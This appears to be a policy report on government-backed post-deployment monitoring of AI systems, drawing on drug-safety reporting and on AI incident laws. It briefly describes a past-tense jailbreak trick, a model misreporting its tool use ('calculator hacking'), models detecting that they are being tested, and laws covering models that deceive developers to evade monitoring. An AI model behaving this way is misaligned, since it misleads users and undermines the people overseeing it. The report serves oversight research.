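# Government-backed monitoring and red-teaming of AI systems after release: design options and precedents from product safety

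## Why products are watched after release, and what this means for AI

Post-market surveillance means watching a product for safety problems after it has gone on sale. Drug regulators collect reports of side effects (pharmacovigilance), transport safety boards investigate crashes, and software companies collect reports of security holes and release fixes. Companies test most of these products before sale, sometimes for years. But these tests involve few people, over a short time, under selected conditions. According to *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005), the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) guidance to drug companies on testing before approval, even a rigorously tested drug will show some of its risks only once tens of thousands or millions of patients take it.

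Developers release AI products in much the same way, testing them first and then making them available to the public all at once. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that governments already gather reports of medical complications, equipment malfunctions and near misses in other fields, and argues that AI needs better monitoring of the same kind.

The *model* is the trained network, which turns a prompt into an output. Most people use a model only as part of a *deployed system*, which also includes everything the company has built around the model in the live product. These additions are the *production scaffolding*. They include the system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not see), tools such as a web browser, memory of earlier conversations, document retrieval, filters, account checks and rate limits. A company can change the scaffolding overnight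 without changing the model, and a failure can occur in a filter or tool that a test of the model alone does not cover.

*Pre-deployment evaluation* is testing before release. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a definition of *post-deployment monitoring* in March 2026, in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4). Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) define "post-deployment" as the whole period after a system enters at least partial working operation, and "monitoring" as any type of measurement, continuous or otherwise. Their definition includes both reading logs and attacking the live product to see whether it breaks. It covers only the system and the components that interact with it directly, so it excludes, for example, surveys of what AI does to the economy.

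### The rule of three

As endoscopic surgery boomed, surgeons began to report series of operations with no deaths, or even no complications. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a short statistical note for these surgeons, pointed out that a complication missing from a series can still happen. A rule of thumb from a 1983 paper by the statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand gives an upper limit on how often it might happen.

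If a harm occurs with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials in a row without harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that would give such a clean run only a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. The true rate may be far below that, or zero, and we cannot determine which from the clean run alone.

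If a drug trial with 3,000 patients finds no case of a serious side effect, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 1 in 1,000. A side effect that common has about a 5% chance of never appearing in such a trial. If it does appear, it may do so only once or twice, and doctors can easily attribute those cases to the patients' illness. If a million people then take the drug, about a thousand of them will be harmed.

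Many trial programs are smaller than this. For drugs meant for long-term treatment of conditions that do not threaten life, the FDA has generally recommended that 1,500 people take the drug before approval, including 300 to 600 who take it for six months and 100 who take it for a year. With 1,500 people, there is about a 22% chance of missing a harm that affects 1 user in 1,000. If a harm affects 1 user in 100 but takes a full year of use to develop, there is a better than one-in-three chance that none of the 100 long-term subjects will experience it.

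The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot. If a company runs 10,000 test conversations and sees no failures, the ceiling on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If the product then handles 100 million conversations a day, the clean test is compatible with up to 30,000 failures a day. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) offers this multiplication of failure rate by volume as a first approximation for independent queries under fixed conditions. To lower the ceiling to one failure a day, the company would need 300 million clean test conversations, equal to three days of the product's traffic.

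Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often a safety test would find no harmful output from a model that produces it at a given rate. The smallest test below is the size of AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests. The next is the size of the largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed.

| True rate of harmful output | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
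|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Safety tests are useful for common failures, as the top row of the table shows. Testing 299 prompts gives a 95% chance of catching a harm that occurs once in 100 prompts. Kaur wrote the paper partly to counter the view that such tests are close to worthless. Surveillance after release is worthwhile further down the table, where harms are rare and the number of users is enormous.

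### Why AI is harder to test than a drug

The 3/*n* ceiling depends on the trials being independent and resembling real use. Drug trials meet these conditions imperfectly, and AI tests often fall far short of both.

The first assumption to fail is that the test prompts are independent. Test writers usually produce prompts in families by rewording a template, and a model that refuses one prompt in a family will tend to refuse the others. Under a standard correction that Kaur applies, prompts in families of 25 with a modest correlation of 0.1 carry about as much information as 29% as many independent prompts. The 10,000 clean conversations above would then count as roughly 2,900, and the ceiling would rise from 30,000 failures a day to about 100,000.

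The bigger problem is that test prompts may not resemble real use. When Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries, prompts within the sets were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real queries. That comparison covers only ordinary users, and the test sets may be closer to what attackers type. Regardless, if a harm arises mainly in kinds of conversation that the testers never tried, a clean test result sets no upper limit on that harm.

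Attackers make this worse because they deliberately look for prompts that make the model fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of putting a harmful request into the past tense, which can be enough to get around a model's safety training. Once someone publishes a trick like that, its frequency in past traffic doesn't predict how often people will use it in the future.

OpenAI has tried to close the gap by testing on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations that users had held with an older model, removed identifying details, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. They used the rate of misbehavior in these replies as a forecast and compared it with the rate after launch. The method worked fairly well, correctly predicting the direction of change 84%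 of the time among kinds of misbehavior whose rate changed by at least half. But it greatly underestimated "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000, compared with 35.2 in real use.

Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the test environment and the live one. In particular, they suspect that they had generated the test replies through a different software pipeline from the one users get. The estimate was off by a factor of 21 even though they tested the right model on real conversations, and they know this only because they measured again after release. Their method can also miss rare failures. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million, but it would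 happen ten times a day in a product with 100 million daily conversations.

The same prompt can also get a safe answer one time and a harmful one the next, because these systems choose their words partly at random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and compared a single run of each prompt with the majority verdict from 20 runs. The two matched on 92.5% of prompts, so a single run would have misjudged about one prompt in thirteen.

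Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this randomness in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce a bad answer, even if it has not yet produced one, then extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small sample to the riskiest in a much larger one. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. This method can predict risk at a much larger scale than simple counting can. But it assumes that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same source, which is the assumption most in doubt. Models can also often detect that they are being tested, which is another reason to distrust good behavior in a test.

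Finally, AI products change after release. A pill has the same chemistry in its third year on the market as in its first, but an AI product gets new tools and system prompts, and people find new uses for it. In the OpenAI data, the typical misbehavior rate varied more within the life of a single model than between one model and the next. Williams and colleagues warn that changes to the system prompt complicate this comparison, but those changes matter to a regulator because they alter the deployed system while its name stays the same.

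### What monitoring covers, and what gets in its way

Because testing before release leaves so much unknown, someone has to measure AI systems afterwards. The study by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the fullest account of what practitioners think that involves. CAISI staff started with 23 papers and eventually reviewed 87. They also held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one with 33 specialists from federal agencies, one with 26 invited experts from outside government, and one with 157 attendees from the NIST AI Consortium. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop remarks and paper excerpts by theme.

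Rao and colleagues ended up with six categories of monitoring, each built around a question.

- **Functionality:** does the system continue to work as intended?
- **Operational:** does the service stay consistent across its infrastructure?
- **Human factors:** is the system transparent to the people who use it, and is its output good?
- **Security:** can it withstand attacks and misuse?
- **Compliance:** does it follow the relevant laws and rules?
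- **Large-scale impacts:** does it promote human flourishing?

Workshop attendees discussed human factors more than the papers in the literature did, and security less. Rao and colleagues think the difference on human factors may be a sign that researchers have neglected how people and AI systems affect each other.

Monitoring AI systems after release faces several obstacles. Practitioners have no trusted standard to follow, and one attendee said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." A developer may not know what its business customers do with its model, those customers cannot see inside the model, and privacy law or contracts may stop either from sharing logs. Systems change faster than the methods for checking them. Companies gain little by reporting their own incidents and may expose themselves to lawsuits. Monitoring also costs money and needs experts who are hard to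 hire.

Other difficulties apply only to particular categories. Live conversations have no answer key, so a reviewer often cannot tell whether an output was correct. Harm spread thinly over thousands of people may never show up as an incident. A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them for anyone to download.

This study reports opinions. CAISI did not record the workshops, the quotations come from notes, and nobody tested whether any monitoring method works. The study is good evidence of what people in the field find hard, but weaker evidence of how often those difficulties cause problems. It also does not settle who should do the monitoring, the most basic question, which attendees raised several times. Governments have dealt with several of the obstacles for other products, such as missing standards, weak incentives to disclose and the lack of a central place to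 send reports.

### Four activities and four kinds of government backing

Checking a released AI system involves four activities. Monitoring, in the narrow sense, means collecting reports of harm and records of use as they come in. In red-teaming, testers try to make the live product fail or cause harm. Reassessment means testing again after a stated change in the system or its use, such as a new model or a new tool. Reward programs pay outsiders who find a repeatable weakness and disclose it under set rules, as software companies do with bug bounties.

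A government can back any of these by running it, requiring it, funding it or protecting the people who do it.

| | Run it | Require it | Fund it | Protect those who do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Monitoring** | An agency collects reports of harm | Companies must keep records and report serious incidents | Grants for researchers who study real use | Confidentiality for people who report |
| **Red-teaming** | Government staff attack the live product | Companies must give outside testers access | Contracts for independent testers | A promise not to sue or ban good-faith testers |
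| **Reassessment** | An agency retests after major changes | Companies must retest when a stated trigger occurs | Public money for test sets and laboratories | Cover for staff who reveal an untested change |
| **Rewards** | An agency pays finders itself | Companies must offer a reward program | An agency adds money to private programs | Legal protection for people who claim a reward |

Existing rules and guidance already fill some of these cells. Under the EU's AI Act, as *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) describes it, companies with high-risk systems must monitor them after sale and report serious incidents. NIST's risk management framework also calls for continuous monitoring, but only as guidance. Whether monitoring is required may matter. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025)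 cites a review that found a plan for surveillance after release in only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA. If so few makers plan for it even in medicine, makers of general chatbots seem unlikely to do it unprompted.

In *Safe beyond sale*, Stein and Dunlop (2024) want governments to set standards, compel reporting, require companies to give vetted outside researchers access to their systems, fund research, and build enough in-house expertise to handle sensitive information. Drug safety regulation already combines measures like these. Manufacturers must report adverse events (harms that follow use of a drug, whether or not the drug caused them), and the regulator runs the database that receives the reports.

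The kind of government backing that suits each activity depends a good deal on who controls the resources it needs. Companies hold usage records on their own servers, so a government that wants them must compel or negotiate disclosure, and then becomes responsible for the privacy of the people in them. Anyone with an account can use a live chatbot, but an outside tester's main worry may be a lawsuit or a ban. A government could remove much of that worry without building its own laboratory.

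## Reports of harm from medicines

In 1957 the West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative, and doctors in dozens of countries prescribed it to pregnant women for morning sickness. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies, most recognizably shortened or missing limbs. No authority was collecting doctors' observations, so the discovery depended on a few individuals. The pediatrician Widukind Lenz warned Grünenthal in November 1961, and the company withdrew the drug in West Germany later that month. In December the Australian obstetrician William McBride wrote to *The Lancet* about the babies he had delivered to women who took thalidomide. Almost 20% had multiple severe abnormalities, while about 1.5% of babies normally have any abnormality. He asked whether other readers had seen the same.

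Governments then set up permanent systems for collecting such observations. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, dates its Yellow Card scheme to 1963. The World Health Organization (WHO) followed in 1968 with VigiBase, an international database. *Birth defects reporting and the use of dydrogesterone* traces VigiBase's origin to the thalidomide disaster.

These schemes rely on *spontaneous reports*, in which a patient, doctor or company tells the regulator that a drug may have harmed someone. The reporter doesn't have to prove that the drug caused the harm, and the MHRA asks people to report suspected side effects even if they are unsure what caused them.

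### The main databases

The American database is the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). In March 2026 the FDA moved FAERS data to a new platform called the Adverse Event Monitoring System. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs EudraVigilance for the EU, and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden maintains VigiBase for the WHO.

The FAERS figures below come from *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* (Lakhan, 2026), and the VigiBase figures come from *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026). The other figures come from the EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance for the European Parliament* (2026) and from the MHRA.

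| Database | Who sends reports | Reports held | Recent intake |
|---|---|---|---|
| VigiBase | Regulators and monitoring centers in 160 countries | 44 million (January 2026) | About 2.7 million a year since 2023 |
| FAERS | Companies, health workers and the public, mostly in the US | 32.8 million (March 2026) | At least 2.1 million (2025) |
| EudraVigilance | Companies and national regulators | 31.3 million (end of 2025) | 1.8 million (2025) |
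| Yellow Card | Companies, health workers and the public in the UK | Over 1.3 million since 1963 | Over 101,000 (2024–25) |

The number of harmed patients is much lower than the number of reports. A case often has follow-up reports that add new information about the patient, so EudraVigilance's 31.3 million reports describe only 17.9 million cases. Some reports are also duplicates. *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026) counted 26.3 million FAERS reports at the end of 2025, and 20.3 million after removing duplicates. Adding the databases together would introduce more duplicates, because VigiBase holds copies of more than half of the FAERS reports remaining after deduplication.

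### From the patient to the database

Suppose a 58-year-old man starts a new arthritis drug and goes into hospital three weeks later with jaundice. His doctor and his daughter both suspect the drug. The doctor calls the manufacturer, and the daughter fills in a form on the regulator's website.

Most reports reach regulators through the company that sells the medicine. In 2025 companies sent 86% of the reports on marketed medicines that reached EudraVigilance. Ball and Dal Pan (2022), who both worked at the FDA, write in *"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance* that the agency receives nearly two million reports a year from industry and several hundred thousand directly from the public. Companies usually pass on what someone else noticed. Among FAERS reports that identify the type of original reporter, Panajotovikj and Mestres found that consumers account for 53%, physicians for 25%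 and lawyers for 2.5%. In Japan's database physicians account for 70%.

The company must file a report once it has four things: an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspect drug and an adverse reaction. The patient's age or sex can be enough, without a name. Staff then decide whether the event is *serious*, meaning that it kills, threatens life, puts someone in hospital, disables them, causes a birth defect or is medically important in some comparable way. The man's jaundice counts because he went into hospital, but a severe headache that he slept off at home probably would not. The company also checks whether the drug's label already lists jaundice, and asks the doctor for missing details.

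EU rules give the company 15 days to report a serious event and 90 days to report any other. In 2025, depending on the type of report, 80% to 97% of companies' reports arrived on time, as did 71% to 86% of those from national regulators. US law also sets a 15-day limit, but only for events that are both serious and absent from the label. Regulators can process reports quickly once they arrive. In September 2026, the MHRA processed 97% of first reports from within the UK within 24 hours.

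A doctor may report "jaundice" while a patient's daughter reports that her father turned yellow. Before a computer can count these reports together, a coder has to give them the same term from MedDRA, the international dictionary of medical terms for regulators. *Analysis of interstitial lung disease in pharmacovigilance databases* describes MedDRA's five levels, which run from terms close to a reporter's own words up to whole organ systems. Drug names also have to be standardized. Lakhan ranked the most reported products in FAERS by their exact names, so a brand and its generic version could count as two products.

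A regulator can receive duplicate reports about one patient when a follow-up report loses its link to the first, or when several companies find the same case in a medical journal. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's software scores each pair of reports for similarity. A match on a rare drug raises the score more than a match on paracetamol. A mismatch between adverse events lowers the score less than a mismatch between drugs, because people describe the same symptoms in different ways. Barrett and colleagues tested a new version on known duplicates, and it found between 40% and 86% of the pairs of drug reports, depending on the country the reports came from. Only 54% of the pairs of drug reports it flagged were duplicates, compared with 41% for the older version.

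### Working out whether a drug stands out

A regulator with millions of reports can't read them all with equal care, so it looks for drugs for which an unusually high share of reports name a particular event. Statisticians call such a pattern *disproportionality*. Suppose the arthritis drug now has 1,000 reports, 30 of them naming jaundice, and the database holds 200,000 reports for all other drugs.

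| | Jaundice | Other events only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthritis drug | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 199,000 | 200,000 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) compares the two shares. Jaundice appears in 3% of the drug's reports and 0.5% of the others:

PRR = (30 / 1,000) ÷ (1,000 / 200,000) = 6

The *reporting odds ratio* (ROR) compares reports that name the event with reports that don't:

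ROR = (30 / 970) ÷ (1,000 / 199,000) ≈ 6.15

The two are close because jaundice is a small part of both groups. If the drug had no special connection with jaundice, we would expect about 5 such reports in its 1,000. To see whether 30 could be a fluke, we calculate the standard error of the logarithm of the PRR:

√(1/30 − 1/1,000 + 1/1,000 − 1/200,000) ≈ 0.18

This gives a 95% confidence interval for the PRR of about 4.2 to 8.6. Panajotovikj and Mestres use a common rule that flags a drug and event if the lower end of the interval is above 1 and there are at least five reports. The arthritis drug easily meets both conditions.

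But the same rule flags 1.6 million combinations of drug and event in FAERS, or 21% of all those reported there. In some of these, the drug didn't cause the event. A diabetes drug, for instance, will collect reports of high blood sugar because the people taking it have diabetes.

Neither ratio measures a patient's risk of being harmed by the drug. If the 30 patients were the only people harmed, the risk would be 3 in 1,000 if 10,000 people took the drug and 3 in 100,000 if a million did, but the PRR would be 6 in both cases. McBride could calculate his 20% because he knew how many of his own patients had taken thalidomide, but Lakhan notes that FAERS has no reliable count of the people exposed to each drug. Regulators have to get that count from other sources, such as the health records behind the FDA's Sentinel system. They also don't know how many other patients were harmed but not reported.

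### Missing reports and extra ones

The best-known estimate of how many adverse drug reactions go unreported comes from *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006), which reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. These studies compared the reports regulators received with the cases researchers found by other means, such as searching patients' records. In the median study, 94% of adverse reactions went unreported. Even among studies of specific serious reactions, the median was 85%.

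The under-reporting rate varies too much for regulators to correct their counts with a single multiplier, which would be about 17 if the rate were 94% everywhere. In the middle half of the studies, it ranged from 82% to 98%, so 30 reports could represent about 170 cases or about 1,500. Deaths are also more likely to reach the database than mild reactions, which makes drugs look deadlier than they are. Among FAERS reports that give a medical outcome, 11.7% mention death, and Panajotovikj and Mestres warn that this substantially overstates how often adverse reactions kill.

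Publicity can change the number of reports much faster than any change in the drug. New Zealand had received 14 reports of adverse reactions to thyroxine, a thyroid hormone tablet, in 30 years. In 2007 the manufacturer changed the inactive ingredients, and the tablets looked different. According to *Thyroxine: anatomy of a health scare* (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, 2009), more than 1,400 reports followed in 18 months, although the active ingredient had not changed. A later study by Faasse and colleagues found that reports increased after television coverage, particularly reports of the symptoms mentioned on air. Some patients may still have reacted to the new tablets, but a regulator that took the counts at face value would have concluded that an old, familiar drug had suddenly become dangerous.

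Lawsuits can have a similar effect. Gastrointestinal cancers made up a larger share of lawyers' reports in both VigiBase and FAERS after 2015, and Panajotovikj and Mestres suggest this may reflect litigation over heartburn drugs. Zantac, a heartburn drug that drew mass litigation over possible contamination, is among the ten most reported products in Lakhan's list, with 356,186 reports.

The ratios do not reliably correct for this. If news coverage doubled the arthritis drug's jaundice reports from 30 to 60, its PRR would rise from 6 to nearly 12. If the coverage instead prompted 2,000 extra reports of nausea, jaundice would make up 30 of 3,000 reports and the PRR would fall to 2, even though the drug was no safer.

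### From a signal to a decision

Because the statistics are easy to distort, experts read the reports behind them. They check whether the reaction began after the patient took the drug, whether something else could explain it, and how well the symptoms fit the suspected condition. Ball and Dal Pan write that this assessment still depends mainly on expert judgment, and that nobody has defined it precisely enough for a computer to carry out.

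Some assessors use a questionnaire to make their judgments more consistent. A popular one is the Naranjo scale, published in 1981, which has ten questions. The man with jaundice would get 2 points because it began after he took the drug, 1 if he improved after stopping, 2 if his doctors ruled out other causes such as gallstones and hepatitis, and 1 if blood tests confirmed the liver damage. A total of 6 would make the drug a "probable" cause. If he took the drug again and the jaundice returned, he would get 2 more points, still short of the 9 needed for "definite", but few doctors would want to try this.

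Many reports contain too little information to assess whether the medicine caused the harm. In FAERS, the FDA's database, 38.5% of reports don't include the patient's age. FDA staff have trained software to identify reports with too little information to assess. Ball and Dal Pan suggest automating this step first, because software did worse on other parts of the causality assessment.

The EU's published figures show how many suspicions remain after review. In 2025 EMA staff examined 1,201 potential signals, about two-thirds of which came from screening EudraVigilance and most of the rest from medical journals. They closed 894, chose to monitor 99 and were still reviewing 175 at the end of the year. The remaining 33 went to the EU's drug safety committee, along with 27 from national regulators. By the end of the year the committee had recommended changing the product information for 26 of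 these 60 and decided that routine monitoring was enough for 12. It was still assessing 21, and the other had led to a formal review of the product.

Some of the label changes were minor, such as adding that the cancer drug afatinib can make eyelashes grow. Others affected how doctors manage a treatment. Clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, can cause a dangerous loss of white blood cells, so patients have regular blood tests. After re-examining this known risk, the committee recommended less frequent tests after the first year for patients whose counts had stayed normal, and had a letter sent to health professionals.

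The formal review concerned a live vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease. The EU had approved the vaccine in 2024, and by May 2025 regulators knew of 17 serious adverse events worldwide in people aged 62 to 89. EMA says that analysis of EudraVigilance data was central to assessing the signal. The patients fell ill soon after vaccination, and their doctors had an obvious reason to suspect the vaccine. Spontaneous reports are good at catching this kind of harm.

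Reports did much less to reveal that the painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, because heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis and a doctor has little reason to blame a pill for one. A drug that slightly raises the risk of a common disease can harm far more people than one that causes a rare and striking defect, but the harm may barely show up in spontaneous reports.

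Regulators can go further than changing a label by restricting who takes a drug, recalling a batch, ordering further studies in some circumstances, or, in the extreme case, ending sales. The MHRA says that in a single year, Yellow Card reports contributed to safety advice on weight loss medicines, liver checks for people taking certain menopause treatments, and the recall of a mislabeled batch of paracetamol. In February 2026, the EU committee recommended withdrawing levamisole, a treatment for worm infections, after a safety review (MHRA, 2026).

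Governments do most of the searching themselves. Between 2018 and 2025, the EU ran a pilot in which drug companies monitored EudraVigilance for selected substances and notified regulators of any signals. The companies sent 61 separate notifications, of which regulators judged 13 valid and confirmed one. The EU has since ended the pilot. Companies may have raised other concerns in their regular safety reports, but one confirmed signal in eight years is still a reason to be wary of leaving signal detection to manufacturers.

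### What AI lacks

Harm reporting works only if someone can name the product, can recognize the harm, and cares enough to report it, and all three conditions are hard to meet with AI systems.

Users generally know the brand of a chatbot, but a brand covers many different systems. If a store's shopping assistant tells a customer to mix two cleaning products that together give off poisonous gas, the customer may not know whose model the store uses. They almost certainly don't know the system prompt or which filters were running that day, and the company may have changed both by the time anyone investigates. This is probably the easiest problem to fix. Companies could give each conversation a code, like the batch number on a medicine box, that identifies the exact version of the deployed system. Users could then copy the code into a report.

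Recognizing harm from AI is harder. Poisoning caused by bad advice is fairly easy to spot, but many AI harms are more like the heart attacks caused by Vioxx, because they also happen for other reasons. A user who makes a bad investment or becomes depressed may never suspect that a chatbot contributed. When criminals use AI to write a fraudulent email, the victim may not know that a model was involved. AI also has no standard vocabulary that every company and regulator must use, as MedDRA is for medicines, so two people could describe the same failure in different terms and their reports would not be counted together.

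The biggest gap for AI may be the lack of people motivated to report harm. Doctors and pharmacists are trained to look for side effects, and drug companies must by law pass on the reports they receive. Even so, most adverse reactions go unreported. Chatbot users usually have no professional watching over them, and someone who gets a chatbot to write working malware has a strong reason not to report it. Medicine is a partial exception, because health workers who use AI have somewhere to report problems. NHS Scotland's *Yellow Card Scheme* (2026) lists AI among the medical devices that people can report.

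Use is easier to measure for AI chatbots than for medicines. A drug regulator must estimate how many people took a pill, but a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can count its users and conversations. If the company shared those totals, a regulator could calculate reports of harm per million conversations, although it would still have to guess how many harms went unreported.

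## Reports of harm from AI systems

AI has no equivalent of FAERS or the Yellow Card scheme. Most of what the public knows about harm from AI comes from news articles, which volunteers and software collect in databases. Rules that took effect in the EU in August 2025 and in California in January 2026 also require companies to submit some reports to governments.

### Databases built from the news

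The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, which the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article. Editors filter the submissions and group articles about the same event, so a robotaxi crash covered by fifty newspapers counts as one incident. In October 2025 the database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*). The OECD runs a similar monitor that uses software to find and classify online news stories. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, call such databases a good first step but warn that entries often lack the information engineers would need to learn from them.

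Both collections miss harms that no journalist covers. Abraham and colleagues measured this gap for self-driving cars in California, where companies testing the cars must report every collision within ten days. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the AI Incident Database never had more than four self-driving incidents in a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions to the state. The database had none in 54% of months, although the state received at least one collision report every month. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and allowing for late news coverage only slightly increased it.

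Part of this mismatch arises because the state counts bumps too minor to make the news, and the database includes some crashes outside California. But a regulator who relied on the database would still have had almost no idea which months were bad.

Abraham and colleagues wanted to use the database the way health officials use patchy case counts in an epidemic. They define six phases for a type of harm: no known cases, rare cases, rapid expansion, a steady high level without effective controls, a steady level with controls, and rare cases because the controls work. To place a harm in a phase, they correct the counts for late reporting, divide by a measure of use, and adjust for media attention. For self-driving cars, the phases from the database matched those from the state's records in 15.3% of months. Chance alone would give 9.7%, so the agreement beyond chance was

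(0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.06

on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. They conclude that experts should assign the phases, using the database as one source among several. As a demonstration they read the articles and picked out three turning points, including the arrival and departure of the robotaxi company Cruise. This is weak evidence that the method works, because anyone who followed the industry already knew about Cruise.

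For deepfakes (fake images, audio or video of real people), there is no official count to check against. The database contains 296 deepfake incidents, and their number surged in 2023, but the adjusted figures put the shift a year earlier, in March 2022. That date depends on a weak measure of use. Nobody knows how many people make deepfakes, so Abraham and colleagues used the number of "stars" that programmers had given eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. The result held when they changed the model's settings, but this doesn't show whether stars track use.

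### What the law requires companies to report

The EU's AI Act contains two duties to report a *serious incident*, defined as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to health, property or the environment.

One duty covers companies that provide high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. It has little practical effect yet, because the EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. According to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

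The other duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026. It covers developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. The Act requires these developers to report "without undue delay" but doesn't specify a number of days, a gap that *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) criticizes. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models does set deadlines, but signing it is voluntary.

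In the US, the main reporting duties come from the states. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the deadlines in California's SB 53 and notes that New York's RAISE Act has adopted California's definition of a "critical safety incident".

| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, most capable general-purpose models | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
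| **Who reports** | Provider of the system | Developer of the model | Developers of frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| **What counts** | Serious incidents | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents |
| **Deadline** | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
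| **Recipient** | National regulators; the AI Office for some systems | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | A state office for AI oversight |
| **Near misses** | No | Mostly no | Only some deception by a model | Only some deception by a model |
| **Penalty** | Fines | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | Up to $1 million for a first violation |

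Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027 and later adds yearly outside audits.

California's definition is narrow. It covers theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, and loss of control of a model, but only when these lead to death or injury. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a danger that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York's legislature had earlier considered a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

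The public will see little of what companies file. California exempts the reports from its public records law and plans to publish only anonymized yearly summaries. EU authorities must also protect confidential business information in the reports they receive.

Almost all of these duties begin only after someone has suffered harm. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) identifies California's deception clause as the only trigger in the EU and California laws that clearly doesn't require confirmed harm. But a developer often can't see the harm. It may find in its logs that a model helped someone with a biological weapon and have no way to learn whether that person built one. The paper argues for reporting before harm occurs if there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organization can see both the danger and its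 results.

Elsewhere, there is often no duty to report serious incidents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* classified 105 records on serious incident reporting and found that 78 showed no rule. The other 27 showed that some kind of reporting was either required or only recommended.

### Whether companies report

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* examined whether companies meet duties like these when something goes wrong. It drew on 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database, keeping 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 after excluding older cases, deliberate misuse, scams, copyright disputes and some other categories. Software searched the articles for words suggesting that a company had monitored the system, reported the incident or withdrawn the product. Among incidents to which the study applied the EU's high-risk reporting rule,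 82.9% showed no sign of a report to the authorities. Companies had recalled, suspended or removed the system in 57.5% of all cases, usually after outside pressure.

These figures mainly show how little evidence of reporting reaches the public. They do not show how often companies broke the law, because the high-risk rules were not yet in force when the incidents happened and a journalist would rarely know about a confidential report to a regulator.

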